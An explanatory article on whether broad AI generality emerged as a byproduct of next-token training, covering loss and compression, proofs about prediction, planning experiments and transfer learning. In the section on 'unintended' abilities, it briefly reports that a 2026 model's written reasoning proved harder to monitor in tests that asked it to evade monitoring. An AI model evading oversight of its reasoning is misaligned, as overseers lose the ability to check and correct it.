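# Did broad generality in AI arrive as a byproduct of narrow training objectives?

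## Training objectives, generality and three meanings of "byproduct"

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train them mainly to predict text, yet the finished models can translate, write software, answer exam questions and pick up new tasks from a few examples in a user's message. None of these abilities is written into the objective of predicting the next piece of text. This has led to a common account of recent AI history, in which engineers trained models for something narrow and got generality as a byproduct. How true this account is depends partly on experiments and partly on the meaning of "byproduct", which people use for at least three different things.

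### What training does to a model

Models process and generate text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Fridge" might be one token, and "refrigerators" two or three. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "She put the milk back in the fridge." The model receives everything before the last word and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, with, say, 60% on "fridge", 15% on "refrigerator", 5% on "car" and small amounts on the others. The text continues with "fridge", so the penalty is the negative logarithm of 0.6, about 0.5. If the model had given "fridge" only 5%, the penalty would have been about 3. The penalty depends only on the probability given to the token that came next, so the 15% on "refrigerator" doesn't reduce it, even though a person would call that a good answer. The loss is the average of these penalties over many predictions, and the training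 objective at this stage is to make it small.

A model's output for a given text depends on its weights, usually billions of numbers that start out random. For each batch of text, the training software calculates how a slight change in each weight would raise or lower the loss. Together, these slopes are called the gradient. The software then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next batch. Nobody writes in a rule for French verbs or long division. Training tends to keep an adjustment that helps with long division if it also lowers the loss, but nothing in the procedure favors it otherwise.

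Developers do this in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage, the model predicts tokens in a very large body of text. In post-training, developers train the same weights further on instructions with good responses, on people's preferences between answers, or on tasks with checkable answers, such as writing a program that has to pass tests. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, a grader scores them, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This changes the objective from predicting existing text to earning high scores, and those scores can measure the skill that the developers want almost directly.

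This matters for any claim about recent systems. In its launch post for *GPT-6 Astra*, released in September 2026, OpenAI credits pretraining and reinforcement learning together and says that the model also had "targeted training for professional environments". Some of the finished product's breadth was therefore an intended result of training, so evidence about Astra cannot by itself show what next-token prediction produces.

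### Generality is not the same as performance

Generality here means the range of tasks a system can do, however well it does each. A chess engine on an ordinary laptop can beat the world champion but can do nothing else, so it has very high performance and almost no generality. A language model is more general because it can summarize a chess game, translate the summary, draft a letter and debug a website, though it may do some of these well and others badly.

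Most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) require both capability and generality. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and argues that a system needs to be highly capable and highly general. Morris and colleagues, at the same company, had earlier divided systems into narrow and general and graded each by performance. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to treating generality as a yes-or-no property and proposed five levels, the highest covering the full range of human cognitive tasks. A graded view of generality fits the history of language models better, since their breadth grew over several generations.

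Breadth is hard to measure. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that a test of one skill, however hard, measures specialization. Researchers can instead run a model through a large and varied collection of tests, or decide in advance which abilities make up general intelligence and score each separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it scores models on ten equally weighted abilities drawn from a standard psychological model of human cognition. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

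GPT-5's total hides an uneven profile. The model earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, nine points out of ten for general knowledge, four for working memory, and none for storing new information over the long term. In a person, this profile would indicate a neurological disorder. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* criticizes the averaging because strength in one area can mask total absence in another. A system with nine perfect abilities and no long-term memory would score 90%. Instead of a single total, Burnell and colleagues propose a profile of ten cognitive faculties of their own. For each faculty, they would compare a system with the distribution of scores from a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Falling below the median person on one faculty would then show up as a weakness, regardless of the other nine results. In March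 2026 they could not yet fill in such a profile, because good tests were scarce for learning, attention, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and social cognition.

The usual word for this unevenness is "jagged". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies it to general-purpose systems that handle a wide range of well-scoped tasks but still let a simple error derail a long project. Jaggedness is a practical problem because people cannot easily tell which tasks a system will do badly. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment with management consultants in which AI substantially improved their work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. Language models are therefore general, but their abilities are less even than people expect of one another, although models that do better on one benchmark tend to do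 better on others.

### How general are the strongest models in late 2026?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI president Greg Brockman said he personally believes the company has reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

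A serious case for the claim rests on computer use. Companies used to write a separate connector for every program they wanted a model to operate. But that software already has an interface for humans, who are very general users, so a model that can handle a screen, keyboard and mouse gets access to all of it. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports Brockman making this argument. The demonstrations support it fairly well. Astra laid out a circuit board, animated a car transmission, and drafted a tax return from a wage statement. It also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous bound of 240.

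OpenAI's own results also show that Astra's performance is uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 0.84 out of 1 on a test built on string quartet scores, up from 0.19 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, and 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, a biology test.

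The result that drew the most argument came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designed the games, tested Astra in two ways and published both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software around a model that controls its memory and tools). It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's reasoning between steps. The foundation called this meaningful progress toward generalization but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Unlike much of the world, the games have fixed rules and closed goals.

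TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for Sol, which had run on the standard harness. That comparison was unfair, but the fair one, 62.7% against 7.8%, still shows an enormous jump. Burnell and colleagues offer a respectable argument for counting the harness. They hold that evaluators should test the whole system, including built-in tools, because the parts are increasingly hard to separate and users get the whole system anyway. They concede that a person would then seem to become more intelligent on picking up a calculator. Astra's higher score is probably more useful for deciding what to delegate to it, while its lower score is more useful for assessing what training put into the weights.

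Other evaluators reported less favorable results. According to TNW, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its broad Intelligence Index, the same as Sol and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Hallucination on the firm's knowledge test fell from 92% to 51%, but results on banking support, scientific Python and long-context reasoning got worse. TNW also cites Fortune's finding that OpenAI changed five published metrics after the launch. Two Stanford researchers saw this as a habit of re-running tests until the scores improve, while Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI replied that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a release. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, researchers also warn that the record scores rely on heavy prompt optimization. OpenAI maintains that its ARC-AGI-3 settings better match real use and do not specifically target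 the benchmark.

Some critics object to the concept of AGI more than to the scores. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra against, and asked why economic value should set the threshold for intelligence. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expects people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding skeptic of language models, considered Astra a genuine advance, but in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he questioned how robust its abilities will prove on open-ended tasks. OpenAI's leaders also see the definition as unsettled. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*), and chief executive Sam Altman has called it an irrelevant marketing term while suggesting that it is "sort of" here.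 A clip that spread in November seemed to show Altman declaring AGI achieved. 金融界's *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026) reports that, in context, he had said no clear line separates having AGI from not having it.

On this evidence, the strongest models are very general by any standard from before 2020, but nobody has shown that they match a capable adult in every domain. Their breadth needs explaining whether or not they count as AGI, and none of these critics describes Astra as a narrow system.

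### Unspecified, unintended, unpredicted

An ability is *unspecified* when the definition of the training objective does not include it. This is close to trivial for pretraining. The next-token objective specifies only prediction, so everything else a pretrained model can do is unspecified, including using correct grammar. The objective may still strongly reward an ability that is a byproduct in this sense, and many of the interesting cases are of this kind.

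An ability is *unintended* when the developers did not seek it. Computer use is unspecified by pretraining but not unintended. Brockman recalled, in Franzen's account, that researchers in OpenAI's earliest days discussed training an agent on pixels, keyboards and mice. A recollection at a product launch is weak evidence about what people wanted ten years before, and the company's early research papers are a better guide. Still, if Brockman is even roughly right, OpenAI's researchers wanted this ability from the start. By contrast, another property of the same model seems to have been unintended. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. The company described the decline as serious and made reversing it a research priority.

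An ability is *unpredicted* when nobody forecast it, which can happen even when developers were working toward it. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, its designers expected AI systems to keep needing many more moves than people to solve an unfamiliar game. With OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median human solver on 96% of levels. This kind of efficient learning is a declared goal of much AI research, so the result was wanted even though the test's designers didn't expect it.

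Forecasts can also be partly wrong. One group of researchers tracks the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete half the time without writing out its reasoning. From data up to April 2026, their median projection was that this length could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their rough estimate for Astra, in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, is already about 15 to 40 minutes. They predicted the ability but missed the date by years, so it counts as "unpredicted" only if a forecast has to get the timing right as well as the direction.

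Generality could therefore be a byproduct in one sense and not in another, and each sense requires different evidence. The training objective is written down as a formula. Evidence of what researchers intended has to come from what they wrote before the results were known, and evidence that generality was a surprise has to come from dated forecasts.

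## Why predicting the next token rewards more than the next token

A model can lower its loss by getting better at translation, arithmetic or chess, because the text it has to predict includes translations, sums and chess games. How far this reward extends is mostly a mathematical question. Even where the reward exists, training sometimes can't make a model good enough to get it.

### From single tokens to whole documents

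Take a document of n tokens, t₁ to tₙ, from the training distribution p, and write q for the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. As a formula, the loss averages the penalties over the n tokens and over all such documents:

$$L(q) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[-\log q(t_1) - \log q(t_2 \mid t_1) - \dots - \log q(t_n \mid t_1,\dots,t_{n-1})\Big]$$

The chain rule of probability gives the probability of a whole document as the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.1 as the first token, "cat" 0.02 after "The", and "slept" 0.05 after "The cat". It then gives the three-token document a probability of 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.0001. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of its probability, and logarithms turn products into sums, so the three penalties add up to the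 negative logarithm of 0.0001. Lowering the next-token loss is therefore the same as raising the probability of whole documents, as Cao and Vempala (2025) prove in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*.

The expected total loss for a document is the sum of two parts. The first is the entropy of the text, which is the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over documents is from the real one and equals zero only when the two match. Training can't reduce the entropy, so it can lower the loss only by reducing the divergence. If a model's proofs go wrong more often than the proofs in its training text, or its rhymes fail more often, that mismatch raises its loss on some tokens.

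### Prediction as compression

The same quantity measures how far a model can compress text. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, described an experiment in which a person guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time and was told the correct letter after each miss. The guesser got 89 of 129 letters and spaces right. Shannon then rewrote the passage, replacing each correctly guessed character with a dash. An exact twin of the guesser could restore the original from this "reduced text", because the twin would make the same guesses. The reduced text therefore encodes the whole passage, and a better guesser leaves fewer letters to send.

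Shannon used further guessing experiments to estimate how much information English carries. When guessers knew the preceding 100 letters, he estimated that each new letter carried between 0.6 and 1.3 bits, compared with 4.76 bits if all 26 letters and the space were equally likely. The guessers used their knowledge of vocabulary, idiom and grammar, as well as the sense of the passage. They made most of their errors at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the line of thought could branch.

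An algorithm called arithmetic coding does the twin's job by using a language model's predictions to compress text and recover it. It stores a token that the model gave probability p in about −log₂ p bits. If the model gave "fridge" a probability of 0.6, storing the word takes 0.74 bits, and at a probability of 0.05 it takes 4.3. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the length of the whole file as the sum of these terms, which is the loss formula without the averaging. Current training methods therefore "use a maximum-compression objective", according to *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023).

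Some early forecasts about language models relied on the link between prediction and compression. Anything that makes text more predictable, including facts about the world, also makes it more compressible. This reasoning is sound, but it leaves out the size of the model. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) points out that a full description of the data includes both the encoded text and the model needed to decode it. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, compresses text far better than standard tools such as gzip, but only if its weights are excluded from the total. The next-token loss also excludes them. It rewards a short encoding of the text, whether the model achieves it through general rules or a huge store of memorized detail.

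### What a rare fact is worth

Suppose a passage asks for the capital of Burkina Faso and the next token is the answer. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 has a loss of 2.32 bits on that token. At 0.9 the loss is 0.15 bits, so knowing the fact reduces it by about 2.17 bits, which is a lot for one token. But if such tokens occur once in 100,000, the average loss falls by only about 0.00002 bits.

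A tiny improvement on a very common word can lower the average loss more than learning a rare fact. In Shannon's figures, "the" accounts for 7.1% of English words. If it had the same share of tokens, raising its probability from 0.50 to 0.51 wherever it occurs would lower the average loss by about 0.002 bits, over ninety times as much as learning the capital. The gradient adds up contributions from all the tokens in a batch, so early in training it mostly reflects common patterns. Learning the capital still helps, since it would come up ten million times in a trillion tokens of text and save about 2.7 megabytes. But a model may learn it late, after the easier and more frequent improvements have run out. Michaud and colleagues built an account of scaling on this idea in 2023, as Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) note in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token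 Predictors*. In that account, larger models and longer training let a model pick up increasingly rare skills.

Token frequency can't be the whole explanation. A skill's value in training depends on how often it helps, and a general skill such as addition helps predict many different tokens that are each very rare. Some common patterns are also hard to learn. Still, the arithmetic of average loss explains how two models with almost the same loss can differ in whether they can do something people care about.

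### What minimizing the loss guarantees

The chain rule guarantees good documents only if the predictor is perfect. Real models still make small errors on single tokens, and these might add up to text that becomes incoherent after a sentence. Cao and Vempala therefore ask how well a model trained only to predict the next token generates the next k tokens.

They measure this with a *distinguisher*, a program that reads the beginning of a real document and the k tokens that follow, and outputs 1 or 0. It could be a grammar checker, or a program that redoes a sum and outputs 1 when the answer is wrong. Its *advantage* is how much more often it outputs 1 on the model's continuations than on the real ones, averaged over all positions in the text. If it outputs 1 on 12% of the model's continuations and 2% of the real ones, its advantage is 0.10. Older models that predicted each word from the previous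 two would easily fail this kind of test, since a distinguisher that reads four or more words can detect their broken grammar.

The theorem concerns recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read text one token at a time and carry a working memory forward. Given a window of k tokens, a tolerance ε, and limits on the distinguisher's size and running time, the procedure is to train an RNN to the lowest next-token loss possible for its size, do the same for a slightly larger one, and compare the two. With probability at least 0.9, this is enough to find a model against which no distinguisher within those limits has an advantage above ε. The model's size grows polynomially with k, 1/ε, and the distinguisher's size, and does not depend on the length of the documents.

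Nobody has to build the distinguisher or even think of it. Suppose the training text contains algebra and a small network could check each step. Over stretches of up to k tokens, a model that meets the guarantee must write steps that pass the check about as often as the real ones do, even though nothing in its objective is specific to algebra. This is the most exact account available of how training can push toward an ability that nobody specified.

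The proof works by *boosting*, which means using a detected fault to repair the model. If a distinguisher has an advantage of α, the repair multiplies the model's probability for each k-token continuation the distinguisher flags by e^−α, then rescales all the probabilities so that they again add up to 1. Flagged continuations were too common in the model's output, so this moves the model closer to the real text. The repair lowers the loss by at least α²/4k when applied to suitably chosen blocks that don't overlap. A somewhat larger RNN can carry out the whole calculation internally.

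If a somewhat larger network can't lower the loss by ε²/4k, no distinguisher within the limits has an advantage above ε, because such a distinguisher would make that improvement possible. The loss can drop by that much only a limited number of times, because it starts at the logarithm of the vocabulary size for a model that guesses uniformly and can't go below zero. For Shannon's 27 symbols, with a ten-symbol window (k = 10) and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 13,000 drops. If the starting size is chosen at random from a range of ten times that many sizes, the chance that no such drop follows is at least nine in ten.

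The theorem's setting differs greatly from ordinary training. Most current language models are transformers, a different architecture from the one in the theorem. The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for a given model size, which gradient descent isn't guaranteed to do, and Cao and Vempala leave open how much data it would take. The resulting model may need a running time exponential in k, because the repair runs through every possible continuation. The guarantee also doesn't extend to rare skills. The advantage is an average over all positions, so if a model fails only on a token that occurs once in 100,000, a distinguisher with a ten-token window gains an advantage of at most about 0.0001. Ruling out such a failure requires a tiny ε, and the bound on model size grows with 1/ε⁴.

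Some of the running time seems unavoidable, and Cao and Vempala show why with the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program can produce any number of true sentences like this by picking two primes, multiplying them, and writing the product before the primes. A language model is given the product and must predict the primes, which means factoring the number. Under the usual cryptographic assumption that factoring is hard, any efficient next-token model fails on nearly all such sentences once the numbers are long enough. Predicting this text is therefore harder than writing it. The objective rewards the ability to factor large numbers just as it rewards grammar, but that reward is no use if the model has no feasible way to factor them.

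### How training builds features that don't help with the next token

It remains to explain how a gradient made of single-token errors produces internal computations that help predict later tokens. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in the text. At each position, these weights compute lists of numbers called activations, layer by layer, and a mechanism called attention makes the activations of earlier positions available at later ones. A *feature* here is information that researchers can read off the activations, such as whether a word is a noun. Rofin and colleagues divide the gradient behind any such feature into parts that correspond to three routes, and prove that the parts add up to the full gradient.

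In "She put the milk back in the fridge", the model reads "milk" and then has to predict "back". In *direct learning*, the error on "back" changes what the model computes at "milk". In *pre-caching*, the error on "fridge" also changes that computation, because later positions read from "milk" through attention. Training can therefore make the model represent at "milk" that the object needs to stay cold, which doesn't help predict "back" but does help predict "fridge", four tokens later. *Circuit sharing* happens because the model reuses its weights. If recognizing food helps predict the next token in some other sentence, the weights that learned to recognize it also run at "milk", whether or not the result is useful there.

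To test the account, the researchers blocked these routes in small transformers. They removed pre-caching with "myopic" training, which stops errors at one position from adjusting activations at another (Wu et al., 2024). They removed circuit sharing by using one set of weights for the first part of the text and another for the rest.

In a toy task called Majority, the model reads ten random tokens and then has to output the most common one. Every version learned this almost perfectly, with an accuracy of 0.96 even without pre-caching or circuit sharing. In Conditioned Majority, the model has to output the token that most often came right after an "A". In a natural solution, one attention layer marks the tokens that follow an "A" and the next layer counts them, much as the induction heads behind in-context learning work. The marks don't help the model predict the random tokens, so it can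 learn to make them only from errors at later positions. The models reached an accuracy of about 0.99 to 1.00 with pre-caching and only 0.76 without it, whether or not circuit sharing was in place.

The effect also appears in language. On a collection of simple children's stories, small models without pre-caching ended with a loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for ordinary models, which means the ordinary models typically gave the correct token about twice as much probability. Parts of speech and grammatical relations were about equally easy to read from both kinds of model's activations, so basic syntax seems to need only direct learning. Pre-caching did matter for a broader property, how far into the story a token was.

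The same division helps explain a puzzle about OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. In 2023, Li and colleagues found that its activations contained the state of the board, which the model had never seen. People often cite this as evidence that predicting sequences leads to a model of the world behind them. Vafa and colleagues later found that this board model was fragile, especially at distinguishing positions that allow the same next moves.

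Rofin and colleagues trained their own version and sorted the occupied squares by whether switching the disc's color would change the set of legal moves. If it would, the square matters for the next token. Simple readout tests recovered the state of these squares better than that of the others, and the gap grew in deeper layers. They then retraced training step by step and measured how much each route had contributed. Direct learning had a clearly positive influence on the squares that mattered for the next token (a 95% interval of 2.9 to 12.4 on their scale), but its influence on the others was indistinguishable from zero (−4.7 to 2.7). The model learned to represent those other squares only through pre-caching (0.6 to 3.1) and circuit sharing (2.9 to 9.9).

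So OthelloGPT represents the whole board, but some squares less reliably because they mattered less for its training objective. These figures cover only the 16 central squares in one small network, so the exact numbers matter little. The pattern is still a useful correction to both sides of the dispute over world models. Next-token training can lead a model to represent the situation behind the text, and that representation is likely to be better where its details affect the next token.

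### The "only a next-token predictor" objection

People who call a language model "only a next-token predictor" usually mean that it can't think ahead. Predicting the next token isn't easy, though, and Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that language models were already better at it than people. But *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024), which gives the most careful version of the objection, notes that the models' advantage may reflect stored knowledge more than planning.

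Bachmann and Nagarajan worry mainly that a model trained to predict the next token may never learn the plan it needs. The chain rule doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that some next-token predictor fits the data, and training may not find that one. They set aside the popular objection that errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of a mistake on every token, the chance of at least one mistake in 200 tokens is about 87%, but that is a problem with carrying out a plan, and software that checks the output and backtracks could repair it.

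The test is a path-finding puzzle in which several arms run out from a central point. The model gets the connections in shuffled order and the endpoint of one arm, and must write the path from the center to that endpoint. The only hard part is choosing the right arm at the start. Working backward from the endpoint would make that easy, because every point has just one predecessor.

During training, the model predicts each token with the correct earlier tokens in front of it, which is called *teacher forcing*. Given the correct first step, it can find all the others by looking up the next connection. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The model learns the cheat quickly, and after that, only predicting the first step can train it to search backward. Any mistake in that search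 spoils the answer, so a half-learned search lowers the loss no more than a guess does.

The models failed even on new puzzles of the same kind they had trained on. With d arms, they chose the right one about 1/d of the time, the same as guessing. This held for transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2, and for Mamba, a different architecture. When the researchers had the models write the path backward, accuracy rose sharply, and even models trained from scratch solved the puzzle. The original training objective did reward planning, since guessing among five arms adds 2.3 bits to the loss on every path, but gradient descent didn't produce a model that planned.

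Researchers disagree about how much this shows about language models. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) calls the broader claim "unfounded, or at least extremely limited". Small changes, such as hiding some of the earlier correct tokens or listing each arm's connections in order, made the puzzle learnable with standard next-token training. Frydenlund argues that the original setup gives away so much of the answer that the model never learns the smaller steps of the search. The changes refute the claim that the puzzle is impossible to learn this way, but they worked poorly on larger graphs, so they don't show that the difficulty goes away.

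Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) found an exception in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. They trained models on one fixed graph until the models had memorized its connections, instead of showing a new graph in each prompt. These models found paths to endpoints they had never been trained to reach, even on very large graphs. Distances between points in their internal representations reflected distances along the graph, even for points that never appeared together in training. Pretraining also stores facts in the weights, so this may be the more relevant case for knowledge of the world, though the evidence so far comes only from symbolic puzzles.

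The choice of objective still makes a difference. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained models to predict several future tokens at once. On a two-armed version of the puzzle, models that predicted one extra token reached 100%, while those with ordinary training stayed at 50%. When every point branched, which removes the cheat, models with ordinary training did start to learn. On logic puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions, predicting seven tokens raised the score from 10% to 87%. On an arithmetic game, the gain was only from 60% to 65%. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains on mazes and Sudoku from a method that has the model work through several future steps internally before it outputs a token. However, in the experiments of *Next-Latent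 Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), several multi-token objectives made next-token prediction worse.

The failure also matters less when a model can write before it answers. The arm puzzle becomes easy once the model has written out the backward path, and Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge earlier results in which written intermediate steps make otherwise unlearnable tasks learnable. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games show that a system built on a next-token predictor can plan. But because current models get much of their training in this kind of reasoning from reinforcement learning, the results can't show that the system learned to plan from next-token prediction.

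The best evidence for planning without written steps comes from inside the models. The choice between "a" and "an" depends on a word that hasn't appeared yet, so predicting the article well takes some idea of the noun. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The 14-billion-parameter model usually produced "an" where it was correct, while the two smallest models always produced "a". In the larger models, features for "accountant" were already active before the article. Switching those features off made "an" less likely and strengthening them made it more likely, so the models were using this information to choose the article.

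The Qwen3 models showed much less planning in verse. They often identified a rhyme early but seldom shaped the words before it, whereas Lindsey and colleagues had found in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku settled on "rabbit" as a rhyme before starting the line and built the line toward it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) did find signs of the coming rhyme at the line break, but only in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models it tested. Those signs come from probes, small programs trained to read information out of the activations, and Hanna and Ameisen warn that a probe can pick up information the model never uses. Rofin and colleagues found that in Gemma 2, a small Google model, the features that mainly served later tokens were less useful for predicting tokens a few places ahead than the features that served the immediate next one. Some apparent foresight may therefore arise without a plan, because similar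 information helps predict neighboring tokens.

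## Transfer: features learned for prediction and reused elsewhere

Transfer is an improvement on one task that results from training on another. It can happen when a feature that helps a model predict text is also useful for a task nobody trained the model on. For example, if a model tracks whether a review is favorable because that makes the rest of the review easier to predict, someone can use the same information to separate favorable reviews from unfavorable ones.

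### How pretraining saves labeled examples

Suppose someone wants to sort product reviews into positive and negative and has 200 labeled examples. A network that starts from random weights has to learn everything from those examples, including that "not bad" is mild praise. With transfer, researchers first train a network to predict a large amount of unlabeled text. They then run each labeled review through the network and record its activations. They fit a small classifier to these activations, usually logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the review is positive. The network doesn't change. In fine-tuning, the main alternative, researchers add a new output layer and continue training the whole network on the labeled examples.

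Reusing features learned for prediction reduces the number of labels needed, because the classifier doesn't have to learn the concept from scratch. If prediction has already produced a feature for favorable opinions, the classifier only needs enough labels to identify that feature. A small classifier can't make up for a missing feature.

Language researchers had long used a simpler kind of transfer based on word vectors, lists of numbers learned from the words that tend to occur near one another. But a word has the same vector in every sentence, so the vector for "good" doesn't change when "not" comes before it. A language model's features for "good" can change, because they depend on the preceding text.

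### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units for a month, solely to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then fitted logistic regression to its activations to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard test. The classifier got 91.8% right, compared with 90.2% for the previous best system, which combined 30 models.

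The network also needed far fewer labels. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), it matched an established convolutional network with 11 labeled examples and the previous best system with 232, while each of those systems had trained on 6,920. It did not need less data overall, since it had already trained on 38 billion characters of reviews.

The classifier used a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, and the researchers noticed how few units it kept. A single unit carried nearly all the information about sentiment. On film reviews from the website IMDB, a simple threshold on this unit gave 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. When the researchers held the unit at a positive value during text generation, the network produced favorable reviews, and when they held it at a negative value, the network produced mostly unfavorable ones. This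 showed that the network used the unit to choose characters, which a classifier alone couldn't have shown.

The features were much less useful on text unlike reviews. In a test called SICK, a system judges how closely two sentences are related in meaning. The sentences are descriptions such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish". The correlation with human ratings was 0.79, below the 0.86 of an older method trained on books. The features were also limited on Yelp's reviews of businesses, where accuracy leveled off after about ten labeled examples. With all 598,000 examples it reached 95.2%, slightly below a linear classifier that used only short sequences of words. Radford and colleagues suggest that product reviews had taught the network little about hospitality, location and similar topics. They had picked Amazon reviews because they wanted features for sentiment, so the network's "discovering"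 of sentiment was due partly to the choice of data and not only to training on prediction.

### GPT-1 and the gain from pretraining

A year later, two of the same researchers used broader text and fine-tuned the whole network. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer, now known as GPT-1, on BooksCorpus, a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books. Two other systems had already moved beyond word vectors. ELMo fed a language model's activations into a separate network for each task, which added many new weights each time. ULMFiT fine-tuned the language model itself, but it used an LSTM, an older recurrent design with a shorter effective range, and was applied to text classification.

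GPT-1 could use almost the same network for every task because each problem was written as a single sequence of tokens. To judge whether one sentence follows from another, for example, it received the first sentence, a separator and the second sentence. Fine-tuning added only an output layer and representations for the separators, and three passes through the labeled data were usually enough.

GPT-1 beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 datasets. It scored 86.5% on choosing the right ending for a short story, up from 77.6%, and 59.0% on English exams for school students, up from 53.3%. It also set records on questions from science exams and on sentence pairs drawn partly from government reports. Training on books had therefore helped with quite different kinds of text, which training on Amazon reviews had mostly failed to do.

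To find out where the gain came from, the researchers removed one ingredient at a time. The average below covers eight tasks.

| Version | Average | Grammaticality (CoLA) | Sentence similarity (STS-B) | Entailment, large dataset (MNLI) | Entailment, small dataset (RTE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 74.7 | 45.4 | 82.0 | 81.8 | 56.0 |
| No pretraining | 59.9 | 18.9 | 30.9 | 75.7 | 53.8 |
| LSTM in place of transformer | 69.1 | 30.3 | 71.8 | 73.7 | 54.6 |

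Removing pretraining lowered the score by 14.8 points, while replacing the transformer with an LSTM lowered it by 5.6, so pretraining mattered more. The LSTM had one layer and the transformer had twelve, so the second drop doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. The researchers also didn't report results for an LSTM without pretraining, so we can't tell whether transformers benefit more from pretraining than LSTMs do.

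Pretraining helped GPT-1 far more on some tasks than on others. It added 51 points on sentence similarity, which had about 5,700 labeled examples, but only 2 points on the entailment dataset with 2,490 examples. GPT-1 also scored lower on that dataset than an older model trained on several tasks at once. Transfer is more valuable when labels are scarce, but evidently it doesn't always work in those cases.

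### Training first on data without words

GPT-1 was trained and tested on English text. Its advantage could have come from shared content, such as vocabulary and facts, or from general-purpose computation, such as looking back through a sequence for a matching item. To separate the two, researchers have trained models on sequences without words before the usual training on text, a technique called pre-pretraining. They compare these models with a baseline that starts training on the text from random weights. In many of these experiments, they also reset the parts of the network tied to particular tokens and keep only the layers in between.

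Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained language models on strings of brackets before training them on web text. In their most effective bracket language, every opening bracket has to close eventually, but pairs may cross, as in "([)]". The baseline was a billion-parameter model trained on 1.63 billion tokens of web text. The same kind of model, trained first on about 30 million tokens of brackets, reached the baseline's final loss with 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer.

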